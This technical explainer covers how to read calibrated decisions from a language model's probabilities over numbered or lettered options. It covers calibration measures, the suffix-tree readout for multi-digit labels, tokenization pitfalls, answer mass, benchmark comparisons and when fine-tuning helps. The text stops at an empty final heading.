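# Reading calibrated decisions from a language model's probabilities over numbered options, and when fine-tuning is needed

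## Choosing from a fixed list: the task, the models and the measures

Software often needs a language model to choose from a short list of options, such as which team should handle a customer's message, whether a retrieved page answers a query, or whether a command is safe to run. After reading the list, the model assigns a probability to every option before it writes a word, and a program can use those probabilities to decide. The idea is several years old, but it drew wide attention in September 2026, when TypeSafe released Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a list of options and writes no text.

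*What is Jev?* (Jevals, 2026), an explainer from a site unconnected with TypeSafe, includes a recorded example of assigning a support ticket to one of four teams: billing, technical, account or sales. The customer writes that a third payout in one week has failed, that two contractors expect their money by Friday, and that the status page shows no fault. Google's chat model Gemini 3.8 Flash answered with a bulleted list whose first line names the billing team and adds a reason in brackets. Jev returned "billing" with a probability of 0.97.

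A person could work with either answer, but a program has to search the prose for a team's name. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) points out that this search adds delay and fails when the format varies. Developers can fix the format problem by restricting the model's output to one of the four names, but "billing" alone doesn't show how close the choice was. In another request that Jevals recorded, a coding agent proposed a command that would forcibly overwrite the main branch of a code repository, and the options were to run it, ask a person first, or block it. Jev gave "ask" 0.50 and "block" 0.49. A program that received only the winning word would treat this near-tie the same way as the payout ticket. With the probabilities, a cautious developer can block any command for which "block" gets more than 0.2, or send a ticket to a human whenever its top option gets less than 0.9.

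Each of these tasks has the same parts. The *state* is the text to judge, and the *question* specifies what to decide about it and lists the options. A *decision* is the choice of one option. The useful output is a probability for each option, with the probabilities adding up to one.

### From next-token scores to a probability per option

A language model handles text as *tokens*: a token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. These raw scores are *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

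```
p_k = exp(z_k) / sum over all j of exp(z_j)
```

The result is the *next-token distribution*. In a chat, the software draws one token from it, appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

To make a decision, the software can use the next-token scores directly instead of drawing a token. The developer gives each team a label, instructs the model to answer with a label only, and looks at the labels' scores at the point where the answer would begin. Suppose the logit is 3.3 for billing's label and 0 for each of the other three. Since *e* to the power 3.3 is about 27 and *e* to the power 0 is 1, a softmax over these four gives billing 27/30, or 0.90, and each other team 1/30, or about 0.033. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A *readout* is a procedure that turns next-token scores into one probability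 per option. A *letter readout* uses the labels A, B, C and so on, and a *numbered readout* uses identifiers such as [1] and [12].

This works because companies give the models they release *instruction tuning*, a round of training on requests paired with good replies, after the models have learned to continue text. This training makes a model likely to respond to "answer only with the label" with a label.

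*Fine-tuning* is further training on examples of a narrower job, here decisions with known answers. It changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. A developer can merge those matrices into the weights afterwards so that the tuned model takes no longer to run than the original. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) do this in *Releasing the Inner Jev*.

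In the debate about decisions, an *untrained model* is an instruction-tuned model used exactly as its maker released it. It has already been trained extensively, but no one has trained it further to make decisions.

### Calibration, worked on ten tickets

A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% are correct. A rule such as "send everything below 0.9 to a human" relies on this match. In TypeSafe's announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, founder Diogo Almeida (2026) argues that a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time cannot automate it if nothing identifies the 5% it gets wrong.

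Calibration describes groups of predictions and does not guarantee anything about an individual answer, as the Jev case study *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cautions. Calibration depends on the texts as well as the model. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which reruns seven political science studies, warns that probabilities calibrated on one set of texts may not be calibrated on another.

The table shows ten invented tickets. For each one, an invented router assigns the probability shown to the team it chooses and splits the rest evenly among the other three.

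| Ticket | Chosen team | Probability | Right team | Correct? | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | billing | 0.90 | billing | yes | 0.013 |
| 2 | technical | 0.90 | technical | yes | 0.013 |
| 3 | billing | 0.90 | account | no | 1.747 |
| 4 | account | 0.90 | account | yes | 0.013 |
| 5 | technical | 0.70 | technical | yes | 0.120 |
| 6 | sales | 0.70 | sales | yes | 0.120 |
| 7 | account | 0.70 | technical | no | 1.320 |
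| 8 | billing | 0.50 | sales | no | 1.000 |
| 9 | technical | 0.50 | technical | yes | 0.333 |
| 10 | sales | 0.50 | billing | no | 1.000 |

We check calibration by comparing the probability of the chosen team (the *confidence*) with the share of correct answers. The router is overconfident at every level. It got three of four right (75%) at 0.90, two of three (67%) at 0.70, and one of three (33%) at 0.50.

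*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses this into one number. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

```
ECE = 0.4 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.3 × |0.70 − 0.67| + 0.3 × |0.50 − 0.33|
    = 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.05
    = 0.12
```

A lower ECE is better, and zero is perfect. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, because even a perfectly calibrated router would miss at least one of four tickets at 90% about a third of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). A real test needs hundreds of answers, and even then the ECE shifts somewhat with how the tester groups them.

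The *Brier score* uses the whole list of probabilities. The right team has a target of 1 and every other team a target of 0, and a ticket's score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and their targets. Ticket 1 scores (0.90 − 1)² + 3 × 0.033² = 0.013. Ticket 3 scores 1.747 because the router gave 0.90 to billing and only 0.033 to account, the right team. The average over the ten tickets is 0.568. Lower is again better, and a router that gave every team 25% would score 0.75. For yes/no questions, some authors count only one of the two probabilities, which halves the score, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only when the formula is the same.

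Both measures are needed because a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Suppose the router made the same ten choices but gave each a probability of 0.60. Six of the ten are correct, so its ECE would fall to zero. But with all the probabilities equal, they would be useless for deciding which tickets a person should look at. The Brier score reflects this loss, rising to 0.587. Real models can also rank differently on the two measures. In the comparison in *General Decision Models* (2026), SII-Decision-4B has a slightly better Brier score than Intern-Decision-4B (0.383 against 0.399) but an ECE more than five times as high (0.084 against 0.015).

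*Temperature scaling* is the simplest fix for a model that is overconfident throughout. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. In the earlier example, billing's logit was 3.3 and the others were 0. A temperature of 1.5 lowers billing's logit to 2.2. Since *e* to the power 2.2 is about 9, billing's probability drops from 27/30 to 9/12, or 0.75. The other logits stay at 0, and the other teams' probabilities rise to 0.083 each. Billing still ranks first, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order.

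Applying the same temperature to all ten tickets lowers 0.90 to 0.75, 0.70 to 0.55 and 0.50 to 0.41. The ECE falls by half, from 0.12 to 0.06. The Brier score falls only slightly, from 0.568 to 0.552, because most of it comes from the four wrong choices, which remain wrong. A developer finds the temperature by fitting it to decisions with known answers, and should then test it on other decisions. Geuter and colleagues fit one temperature per question type, using families of tasks kept out of training.

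### Jev and the models that followed

*Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes Jev as a variant of the usual language model that accepts text and returns only numbers. TypeSafe itself says that Jev is not a language model and calls it a "System One" model, after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison prefers *decision model*, a term now used for any system that returns a probability for each option and writes no text.

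TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question that Jev answers. A *Choice* question asks for one option from a list of up to 255. A *Noul* question (short for Bernoulli) asks whether a statement is true and returns a single probability. For the payout ticket, Jev gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day. A *Score* question places the state on a scale of ordered levels. For a lukewarm restaurant review, Jev gave 0.69 to level 1, "Mixed", and 0.31 to level 2, "Positive", and returned the probability-weighted average of the levels, 1.31. Li and Wagle observe that all three types amount to choosing from a list, since a yes/no question is a list of two options and a scale is an ordered list. A readout that handles lists can therefore handle all three.

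TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. It attributes Jev's probabilities to its own training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Outsiders can check the price, the speed and the answers, but little else. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), an audit of the first 28 papers on such systems, all posted within nine days of the release, reports that the architecture, training data and reward are unpublished.

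Competitors appeared within weeks. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists models from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare. OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available on 22 October, offers the same three question types and also accepts images.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most of these systems were first compared on JevBench. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) presents version 1.2, from 20 September, which has 534 decisions in four tiers: easy, standard, judge (judging whether an answer is acceptable) and hard. Each system gets a mark out of 100 for intelligence, calibration, speed and cost, and the JevBench Score is the geometric mean of the four. Jev's marks of 90.4, 82.7, 83.3 and 52.0 gave it a score of 75.4 and first place. One low mark reduces the score a lot under this formula. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest mark for intelligence,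 96.8, but came eleventh because of its price.

The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which models' probabilities to trust. Research papers mostly report plain accuracy and ECE instead, using the 231 questions that the benchmark's makers have published. The makers keep the rest private so that nobody can train on them. With only 231 questions, the sampling error alone is roughly five points in either direction for a model that gets about 80% right, so a lead of one or two points on JevBench means very little.

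Geuter and colleagues built a larger set, OpenDecisions, partly for this reason. It has 2,352 questions in 23 languages, including request routing, policy rules, counting traps and pairs that differ only in the order of the options. Their *Capability* score is the average of two numbers from 0 to 100. The first is accuracy corrected for guessing. The second measures calibration and falls as calibration error grows, reaching zero at an ECE of 0.5. The invented router would get about 47 for accuracy (60% correct, where guessing would give 25%) and about 76 for calibration. Fourteen public decision models rank in nearly the same order on OpenDecisions as on JevBench, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is decent evidence that the two sets measure similar things, though the team modeled the mix of questions on JevBench's.

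Researchers were already reading decisions from label probabilities around 2020, when they recast classification as a fill-in-the-blank task and compared the probabilities of a few permitted words. GPT-3 made it common to score answers by their likelihood with no task-specific training. Comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D then became a standard way to mark language models on multiple-choice exams. Tang and Zheng trace most parts of the new interface to these earlier methods. In 2026, developers began to use the probabilities themselves inside running software, where a wrong answer with a probability of 0.97 sends a real ticket to the wrong team.

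Anyone can apply the old method, reading an unmodified model's probabilities, to a freely available model in an afternoon. Training a model to make decisions takes labelled data and computing time, and may make the model worse at other things it does well. When is the old method enough, and when is training necessary?

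## How probabilities are read from numbered options

To read a decision from an unmodified model, a developer needs a prompt, a label for every option and access to the next-token scores. Letters are the easiest labels because each one is a single token, but there are only 26, and some decisions have many more options. Banking77, a public dataset of questions from bank customers, has 77 categories, and CLINC150, a dataset of user requests, has 151. Numbers have no such limit, though a number such as 12 may take several tokens. In October 2026 Li and Wagle published a numbered readout that handles numbers that span several tokens.

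### From the prompt to a probability

For the payout ticket, their prompt would look like this:

```
State: A third payout in one week has failed. Two contractors ...
Options:
[1] billing
[2] technical
[3] account
[4] sales
Select one option. Answer only with its bracketed numeric identifier.
```

The software wraps this text in the model's chat template (the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the reply) and turns off thinking mode, in which some models write out their reasoning before they answer. It then begins the model's reply with `Best answer: [`, so the natural continuation is a number and a closing bracket. For option 3, the continuation is `3]`, which Li and Wagle call the option's *suffix*.

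The model never actually writes a suffix. The software works out how likely each of the K suffixes is, one token at a time. It takes the probability of the suffix's first token after the opening, then the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the bracket. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole suffix. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, which comes to the same thing and avoids very small numbers:

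```
s_k  = sum over the tokens of suffix k of log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the suffix)
P(k) = exp(s_k) / sum over all j of exp(s_j)
```

So exp(s_k) is the probability that the model continues the opening with exactly `k]`. The second line divides it by the total for all K options so that the results add up to one.

### Why the closing bracket is needed

Suppose a list has 12 options and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits numbers into single digits. The label 12 is then the token "1" followed by the token "2". In this invented example, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.35 after the opening. Options 1, 10, 11 and 12 share the 0.45 because their labels all begin with "1". The closing bracket has a probability of 0.50 after "1" and 0.98 after "2", so option 2 is more probable than option 1. The table gives the remaining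 numbers.

| Option | Calculation | Probability of the suffix | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 × 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.35 × 0.98 | 0.343 | 0.353 |
| 3 to 9 together | 0.19 × 0.98 | 0.186 | 0.191 |
| 10 | 0.45 × 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 11 | 0.45 × 0.04 × 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 12 | 0.45 × 0.40 × 0.99 | 0.178 | 0.183 |

Option 2 has the highest probability, at 0.343 against 0.225. A readout that used only the first digit would have chosen option 1 with a probability of 0.45, although nearly half of that belongs to options 10, 11 and 12.

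Any reply that starts with `12` also starts with `1`, so the two probabilities overlap, and dividing by their sum makes no sense. With the closing bracket included, no option's suffix is the beginning of another's (`12]` does not start with `1]`), so a reply can match only one of them. Mathematicians call such a set of strings *prefix-free*.

The formula doesn't correct for length, although option 12 needs one token more than option 2. Readouts that score the text of the options themselves often do. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes one that divides each option's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that a long name such as "technical support" doesn't score lower than "sales" merely because it is longer. Numbers don't need this correction, since the prompt tells the model exactly how to write each label. In the example, it would wrongly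 rank option 12 above option 1 (0.56 against 0.47 per token), even though the model is less likely to write 12.

The same example shows how a readout can disagree with the answer the model would write. If the software let the model write and always took the most probable next token, the model would produce "1" and then the bracket, choosing option 1. Li and Wagle ran this comparison on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion weights. Written answers and the readout had the same accuracy on JevBench and on all five benchmarks where every label has one digit. They differed only where some labels have two digits. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with mostly ten options per question, the readout got 47.1% right and the written answers 46.0%, a gap of nine questions out of 800. On Banking77, the figures were 69.0% and 68.5%, a gap of fifteen questions out of 3,080. Because these gaps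 are small, the main reason to prefer the readout is that it returns probabilities.

A model can also write probabilities as text, for instance "billing: 90%". *General Decision Models* includes systems that work this way. Each token of such a reply requires another run of the model, and the software must then extract the numbers from the text.

### The suffix tree and parallel scoring

Suffixes that begin with the same digit share part of the calculation, so the software arranges them as a tree. With 12 options and a separate token for each digit, the root has one branch for each digit from 1 to 9. The branches for 2 to 9 lead straight to a closing bracket. The branch for 1 splits into a closing bracket for option 1 and the digits 0, 1 and 2 for options 10 to 12.

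A label with d digits takes d + 1 tokens, counting the bracket. For K options the tree therefore has a depth of

```
floor(log10(K)) + 2
```

which is 3 for 12 options or 77, and 4 for 151. Qwen and Llama 2 split numbers this way. The tokenizers of Microsoft's Phi-4 models instead keep up to three digits together, so "1" and "12" are separate tokens that compete directly at the first position. The tree then has a depth of two for any list of up to 999 options, and the trouble in the example disappears. From 1,000 onwards a number again takes several tokens, and the bracket is again what separates the labels. Li and Wagle checked the labels 1 to 1,000 with five tokenizers and found every set prefix-free.

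The scoring is fast because most of the computation goes into reading the prompt, which the model does only once. It keeps the intermediate results in memory (the *key-value cache*), and every suffix starts from them. All the suffixes are known in advance, so the model can process every branch at the same depth together, whereas ordinary generation must produce each token before computing the next. Reading the prompt already gives the probabilities of the first digits. After that, a list of 12 options needs two more short steps, and a list of 151 needs three.

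The public JevBench questions have at most six options each, so one short step for the brackets is enough. This step adds 2.3% to the computation on average. On prompts with images, where the bookkeeping is harder, the scores from the cache matched a full recalculation to within 0.00001.

### Numbers against letters

A letter readout needs no extra steps. Geuter and colleagues put the state, the question and the options into a structured message, label each option with a capital letter, and tell the model to reply with only the letter. *System1-Arena* (2026) does much the same with a plain list of options marked "A.", "B." and so on.

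This approach limits the number of options. The readout by Geuter and colleagues handles at most 16. For longer lists, their software splits the options into groups of up to 16 and then compares the winners in a final round, which can take 17 runs of the model for 256 options. They have not evaluated this mode systematically. *GLiDE* (2026) instead uses 255 single-token codes, starting with the 26 letters and continuing with two-letter codes. But GLiDE is a trained system, so its results can't show how well an untrained model would handle a list long enough to need two-letter codes.

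The closest thing to a like-for-like test of numbers against letters on short lists comes from Geuter and colleagues, who ran both readouts on the same untrained model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the same OpenDecisions questions. Numbers scored 80.5 on Capability and letters 79.6. Most differences between systems in their study carry a margin of about two points either way, so the 0.9-point gap is no evidence that either readout gives better decisions. They kept letters because letters need only one run of the model, which is simpler than the several runs that numbers need.

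Li and Wagle report a larger gap. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, their numbered readout averaged 78.6%, while SemIf, an open-source letter readout, averaged 75.4%. Both used the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B, so Li and Wagle credit the 3.2-point lead to showing the model all the options together and to scoring complete suffixes.

That explanation is hard to accept because SemIf also shows all the options together. Complete suffixes can matter only when some labels have two digits, yet the numbered readout led by 5.6 points on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. The two systems also differ in ways unrelated to their labels. SemIf uses a structured message with its own instructions, while Li and Wagle use plain lines and write the opening of the model's reply.

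Either difference could produce a gap of this size. When Geuter and colleagues replaced their chat prompt with the same text in plain form followed by "Answer:", Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the public JevBench questions fell from 80.1% to 72.7%. Both prompts labeled the options with letters. The same change lowered Capability by 14 points for Gemma 4 12B and by less than one point for Gemma 4 31B.

Starting the model's reply with fixed text can also affect calibration. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) tested such openings on older models and found that they consistently improved calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B, a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.206 to 0.129 on MMLU. Isolating the effect of numbering would require changing only the labels while keeping the instructions, layout and opening the same.

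Speed comparisons between the two systems have a similar flaw. Li and Wagle measured 194 milliseconds per decision for their readout and 46 for SemIf, but their readout used slower 32-bit arithmetic while SemIf used 16-bit. The 2.3% figure is a better guide to how much time the extra step adds. The choice of label is therefore mostly a matter of convenience, unless a list is too long for letters.

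### Tokenization traps

Numbers are convenient partly because they avoid a mistake that is easy to make with letters, which is reading the score of the wrong token. Many prompts end in "Answer:", and the model should continue with a space and a letter. Most tokenizers have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space before it. The right token to read is the bare letter if the prompt already ends with the space, and the token that includes the space if it doesn't.

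*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models, all older than the ones in the current debate. On MMLU, every model scored higher when the space and the letter formed one token. Most gains were below two points, but Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The change also put a different model at the top of the MMLU ranking. Calibration usually improved as well. For example, the ECE of Gemma 3 4B fell from 0.074 to 0.017.

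The handling of the space before the label made no difference for numbered options, because the tokenizer in that test always separates a space from the digit after it. Llama 3.1 8B got 62.2% of MMLU right with numbers, which is better than its score with letters under one spacing convention (61.5%) but worse than under the other (63.9%).

Numbered options can be scored incorrectly if the software tokenizes them separately from the prompt. Some tokenizers, including Llama 2's, treat the start of any string as the start of a word. Given a suffix such as `1]` on its own, they add a word-start token that never appears after an opening bracket, so the software scores a sequence the model would not write. Li and Wagle therefore tokenize the prompt and suffix as one string and take the suffix's tokens from the result. They also check that the prompt's tokens stay the same whichever suffix follows.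 The check would fail if a tokenizer merged the last character of the prompt with the first digit. Ending the prompt with an opening bracket prevented such merges in every tokenizer they tried.

"Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, so for yes/no questions *System1-Arena* adds their probabilities together. Some models also transform their logits before the softmax. Gemma, for example, compresses them so that none exceeds 30. Geuter and colleagues compute the letters' scores from the model's internal state, so they apply the same compression themselves. Leaving it out would exaggerate the differences between options and make the model look more confident than it is.

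### All options in one prompt, or one prompt for each

The numbered and letter readouts both put the full list of options in one prompt. A program can instead ask about each option separately, for instance "Is billing the right team for this ticket?", and compare the probabilities of "yes". The order of the options then cannot affect the answer, and there can be any number of them, but a Banking77 question takes 77 prompts instead of one.

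Separate prompts also seem to make the decisions worse. LLM2Jev, an open-source project that uses separate prompts, reports 76.2% on the public JevBench questions with Qwen3.5-4B, against 81.4% for Li and Wagle's readout of the same model. The difference is only 12 questions out of 231, and the 76.2% comes from the project's own run with its own prompt, so this comparison is as loose as the one with SemIf. There is still good reason to expect worse decisions, because "none of the above" has no meaning without the other options, and a model cannot pick the closest of several near-matches if it sees only one of them.

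Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who built a letter readout at Nokia, report a more direct experiment in *AnyJev Technical Report*. They kept all 18 options of a routing question in one prompt but prevented the model from using the text of one option when processing another. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 9.2%. When they also gave every option the same position in the text, it fell to 4.2%, below the 5.6% expected from guessing. Without these restrictions, and with results averaged over different option orders, the model got 63.3% right.

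The collapse shows that the model relies on comparing the options. The drop is probably larger than separate prompts would cause, though, because nothing in the model's training resembled text with parts hidden in this way. LLM2Jev's 76.2% is far above guessing.

Training appears to recover most of the loss. Geuter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to score each option without access to the others, and it averaged 83.4% on seven public datasets, compared with 85.4% for the same model fine-tuned with an ordinary lettered list. This two-point difference is within the margin of error of nearly four points, but the losses were largest on the two datasets where comparing the options matters most.

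### Checking the answer mass

Normalisation can hide a serious fault, because dividing by the total makes the options' probabilities add up to one even if the model gave every label a very low probability. The total before the division is the *answer mass*, the share of the model's probability that falls on valid labels. In the 12-option example it is 0.97, and the other 0.03 fell on text that does not answer the question. Li and Wagle call the same quantity *legal mass* at each branching point of the tree.

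Zhang and colleagues check the answer mass before looking at accuracy, and they leave out results where it is low. This check revealed a fault in their prompt for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Before writing anything else, gpt-oss has to produce a marker that shows whether reasoning or a final answer follows. The prompt ended just before this marker, so the software was reading letter scores where the model would never write a letter, and the answer mass was 0.000. The answers still looked plausible, so a developer who checked only those might have missed the fault.

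A softmax over the labels depends only on the differences between their logits, so it can give plausible answers even when every letter is extremely unlikely. The letter of the right option may still be slightly more likely than the others. In the final JevBench results, gpt-oss-20b has an answer mass of 0.999 and an accuracy of 70.4%. *System1-Arena* lets the same model write its reasoning first, then reads the labels.

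For current instruction-tuned models with a suitable prompt, the answer mass is usually close to one. Geuter and colleagues found averages above 99% for all four models they tested, and 99.99% for Gemma 4 31B. Given the same chat prompt, the version of Gemma 4 31B without instruction tuning put only 0.13% on the letters, because it had not been trained on the chat markup and continued it instead. It still answered 41% of the public JevBench questions correctly, against 92% for the instruction-tuned version.

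A low answer mass doesn't show how much the results have suffered. When Geuter and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B the plain prompt that ends in "Answer:", its answer mass dropped from 99.9% to 30.1%, but its Capability fell only from 63.6 to 61.5. They read the probabilities of the bare letters after the colon, so some of the missing probability may have gone to tokens that combine a space with a letter.

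A model can have a high answer mass and still give wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model, on sorting messages into 20 discussion groups. It put nearly all its probability on letters, with an answer mass of 0.994, but its accuracy was 26%. Its answers depended mostly on the order of the options, and reversing that order changed 92% of them.

The answer mass can also show when a model prefers an answer outside the listed options on a single question. On nine OpenDecisions questions, Gemma 4 12B's most probable next token was "Neither" rather than a letter. On seven other questions, whose options did not fit the text, Gemma 4 31B's was "None". Normalisation would have made each of these look like an ordinary choice among the listed options. A developer who records the answer mass of every request can send such cases to a person.

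Li and Wagle's fixed opening, `Best answer: [`, weakens this signal because hardly anything except a number can follow it, even when the model would otherwise have written an objection to the options.

### When the interface shows only part of the distribution

Anyone who runs an open model can see the score of every token. Companies that sell access to closed models generally show less. Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens. *Mind the Gap* tested only open models because of this limited access.

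A letter readout can work with a list of only the most likely tokens. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models answer survey questions as people from 59 countries might, and estimated the distribution of answers from the top 20 tokens. They kept the tokens that were valid letters and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. If a letter was missing from the list, they estimated its probability from the total probability not assigned to the 20 listed tokens, and capped that estimate.

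An option missing from the list can't be more probable than the least probable token on it, so that token's probability sets an upper limit. If the twentieth and last token has a probability of 0.0002, a missing option has at most that, and leaving it out cannot change the decision. The estimate becomes unreliable when the answer mass is low, because tokens that aren't labels take up places on the list and labels that matter may be missing.

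The numbered readout is harder to run through an interface like this. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, all nine possible first digits can fit on the list, but the list covers only that first token. For 77 options, the software would have to send another request for each first digit from 1 to 7, extending the opening to `Best answer: [1`, `Best answer: [2` and so on. That works only if the interface lets the caller write the start of the reply. If the tokenizer keeps digits together, the list has only 20 places for all 77 labels at the first position, so most of them will be missing.

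## The case for using the model without training

A readout adds nothing to what a model can do, so if an unmodified model's probabilities already lead to good decisions, the model must have learned to decide during its original training. Zhang and colleagues take this position, writing that "what needs correcting is the readout rather than the model". Li and Wagle also argue that current language models are already decision models. Theodore Lee built SemIf on the same assumption, with no training stage.

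Zhang and colleagues correct the raw probabilities because models are biased toward some labels and some positions in the list, whereas Li and Wagle use the probabilities as they are. Li and Wagle advise developers to start with the unmodified model and to fine-tune mainly when the model is small or the routing task is specialized.

A developer who uses the model without training needs no labeled decisions and can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a decision model with its own output layer needs new training for every new base model. The developer also benefits from improvements in general-purpose models without further training. On the hard questions in the public part of JevBench, Zhang and colleagues measured 59.0% for Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025. Li and Wagle measured 64.9% for Qwen3.5-4B, which came out in 2026 and has an eighth as many weights. The prompts differed and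 there are only about 110 hard questions, so the smaller model may not be better, but it did at least as well in these tests.

Using the model without training is also cheap. Li and Wagle estimate that a million JevBench decisions cost $30 with Qwen3.5-4B, $27 with Jev, and $2,477 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model that writes its answers.

### The main results

On the 231 public JevBench questions, Li and Wagle's readout of Qwen3.5-4B got 188 right (81.4%), the same number as the model's written answers. SemIf, which uses the same model, got 186 (80.5%). A third system, reflex, got 184 (79.7%), although its developers had fine-tuned the model for decisions with LoRA. They now ship the unmodified model.

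The readout also works on long lists of options. With no training on Banking77's 77 categories, the model scored 69.0%, far above the 1.3% expected from guessing but below GPT-5.6 Sol's 86.0%. A bank that used the readout would misroute almost a third of its messages.

The strongest evidence comes from larger models. Geuter and colleagues measured four untrained models on OpenDecisions before training their own decision models. Gemma 4 31B had a Capability score of 79.6 and Jev had 80.1, a difference well within the margin of error. Both scored 71.9 on accuracy, which makes up half of the Capability score. Without temperature scaling, Gemma's Capability score drops to 72.9.

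The way the team built OpenDecisions may have helped the open models a little. Language models wrote most of the questions, and the team kept those that at least two of three open models, reasoning first, answered as intended. This filter removes questions that open models tend to get wrong, and the team didn't use Jev in it. But Gemma 4 31B also does well on questions that weren't filtered this way. It got 91.8% of the public JevBench questions right, compared with 86.6% for Jev, and the two scored about the same on seven public decision datasets (88.4% for Gemma and 88.0% for Jev).

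Two models with equal averages can still differ greatly on individual tasks. On OpenDecisions, Gemma 4 31B was far better than Jev at business use cases (68.6 against 54.4, after correcting for guessing). Jev was better at counting traps (60.4 against 53.4) and at pairs of questions that differ in one detail of the text (68.3 against 55.5).

Jev is also clearly ahead when the answer depends on general knowledge. Across six standard exams and question sets, Jev averaged 92.9%, compared with 88.2% for the untrained Gemma. The gap was widest on MMLU-Pro, at 84.0% to 70.3%. The claim that an untrained model can match Jev therefore applies mainly to decisions where the state contains the information needed, as it usually does when software routes a ticket or checks a rule.

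### Decisions about images

Qwen3.5-4B can read images, and the numbered readout works with them unchanged. Li and Wagle put the image before the state and scored the numbers as usual.

On the public benchmark MMBench, Qwen3.5-4B answered each of 1,292 questions several times, with the options rotated so that each one appeared in every position. A question counted as correct only if the model was right every time. The model passed 82.4% of the questions, where guessing would pass 2.2%. On MMStar, another public benchmark, whose 1,498 questions are meant to be unanswerable without the image, it scored 64.6%, against 26.9% for guessing.

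A model can sometimes work out the answer from the wording of the options, so Li and Wagle repeated both tests without the images. The scores fell to 15.2% and 28.8%. The model was therefore using the images, particularly on MMStar, where its score without them was little better than guessing.

Alibaba reports higher scores for the same model when it writes its answers, with 89.4% on MMBench and 78.3% on MMStar. The test conditions differ, so the readout may not have caused the gap. But the gap on MMStar is nearly 14 points, which is a good reason to compare the readout with written answers before using the readout on images.

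### What 231 questions can show

The comparison between Qwen3.5-4B, SemIf and reflex rests on very few questions. If we treat the 231 questions as a random sample of similar ones, the uncertainty in a score of 81.4% is:

```
standard error = sqrt(0.814 × 0.186 / 231) = 0.026
95% margin     = 1.96 × 0.026 = 0.05
```

The model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be from 76% to 86%. SemIf's 80.5% and reflex's 79.7% are both well inside this range.

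Because all three systems answered the same questions, we can compare any two more sensitively by counting only the questions that exactly one of them got right. The other questions don't help separate them. The untrained model finished four questions ahead of reflex. That lead would be clearest if only the untrained model got those four right and there were no questions that only reflex got right. Even then, if the systems were equally good, a split this one-sided would happen one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125). Researchers usually want a probability below one in twenty, which would take a lead of at least six questions.

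The scores therefore show neither that the untrained model is better than reflex nor that fine-tuning is useless. A real benefit of several points could easily go unnoticed in a test this small. Reflex is also one of the weaker fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Another fine-tuned version, Plumb-4B, has an official score of 89.6% on the same questions.

Many of the public questions are also too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones. Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered all 48 easy questions, 68 of the 72 standard ones and 72 of the 111 hard ones. Even Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest of the eight untrained models that Zhang and colleagues tested on JevBench, got every easy question right.

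The benchmark's unreleased questions are much harder. Li and Wagle list official results on 308 of them, where guessing would get 29.3% right. SemIf got 26.3%, reflex 28.2% and Jev 36.7%. With a margin of error of about five points, only Jev did measurably better than guessing. The list has no score for Li and Wagle's own readout. An 81% score on the public questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a 4B model can handle difficult decisions.

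Zhang and colleagues also ran a much larger test, on 46,320 decisions from a public dataset called BEV Decision Mix. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B got 67.9% right. It beat two small systems trained for decisions, Laya (56.2%) and NanoJev (33.0%, about the same as guessing), but both had been trained on quite different material, which for NanoJev came from four game environments. Nimble, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, got 70.6%. The margin of error is about 0.4 points, so chance cannot explain Nimble's 2.7-point lead over the untrained model. Nimble could also process longer inputs, so fine-tuning may not account for all of that lead.

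### How accuracy depends on the model

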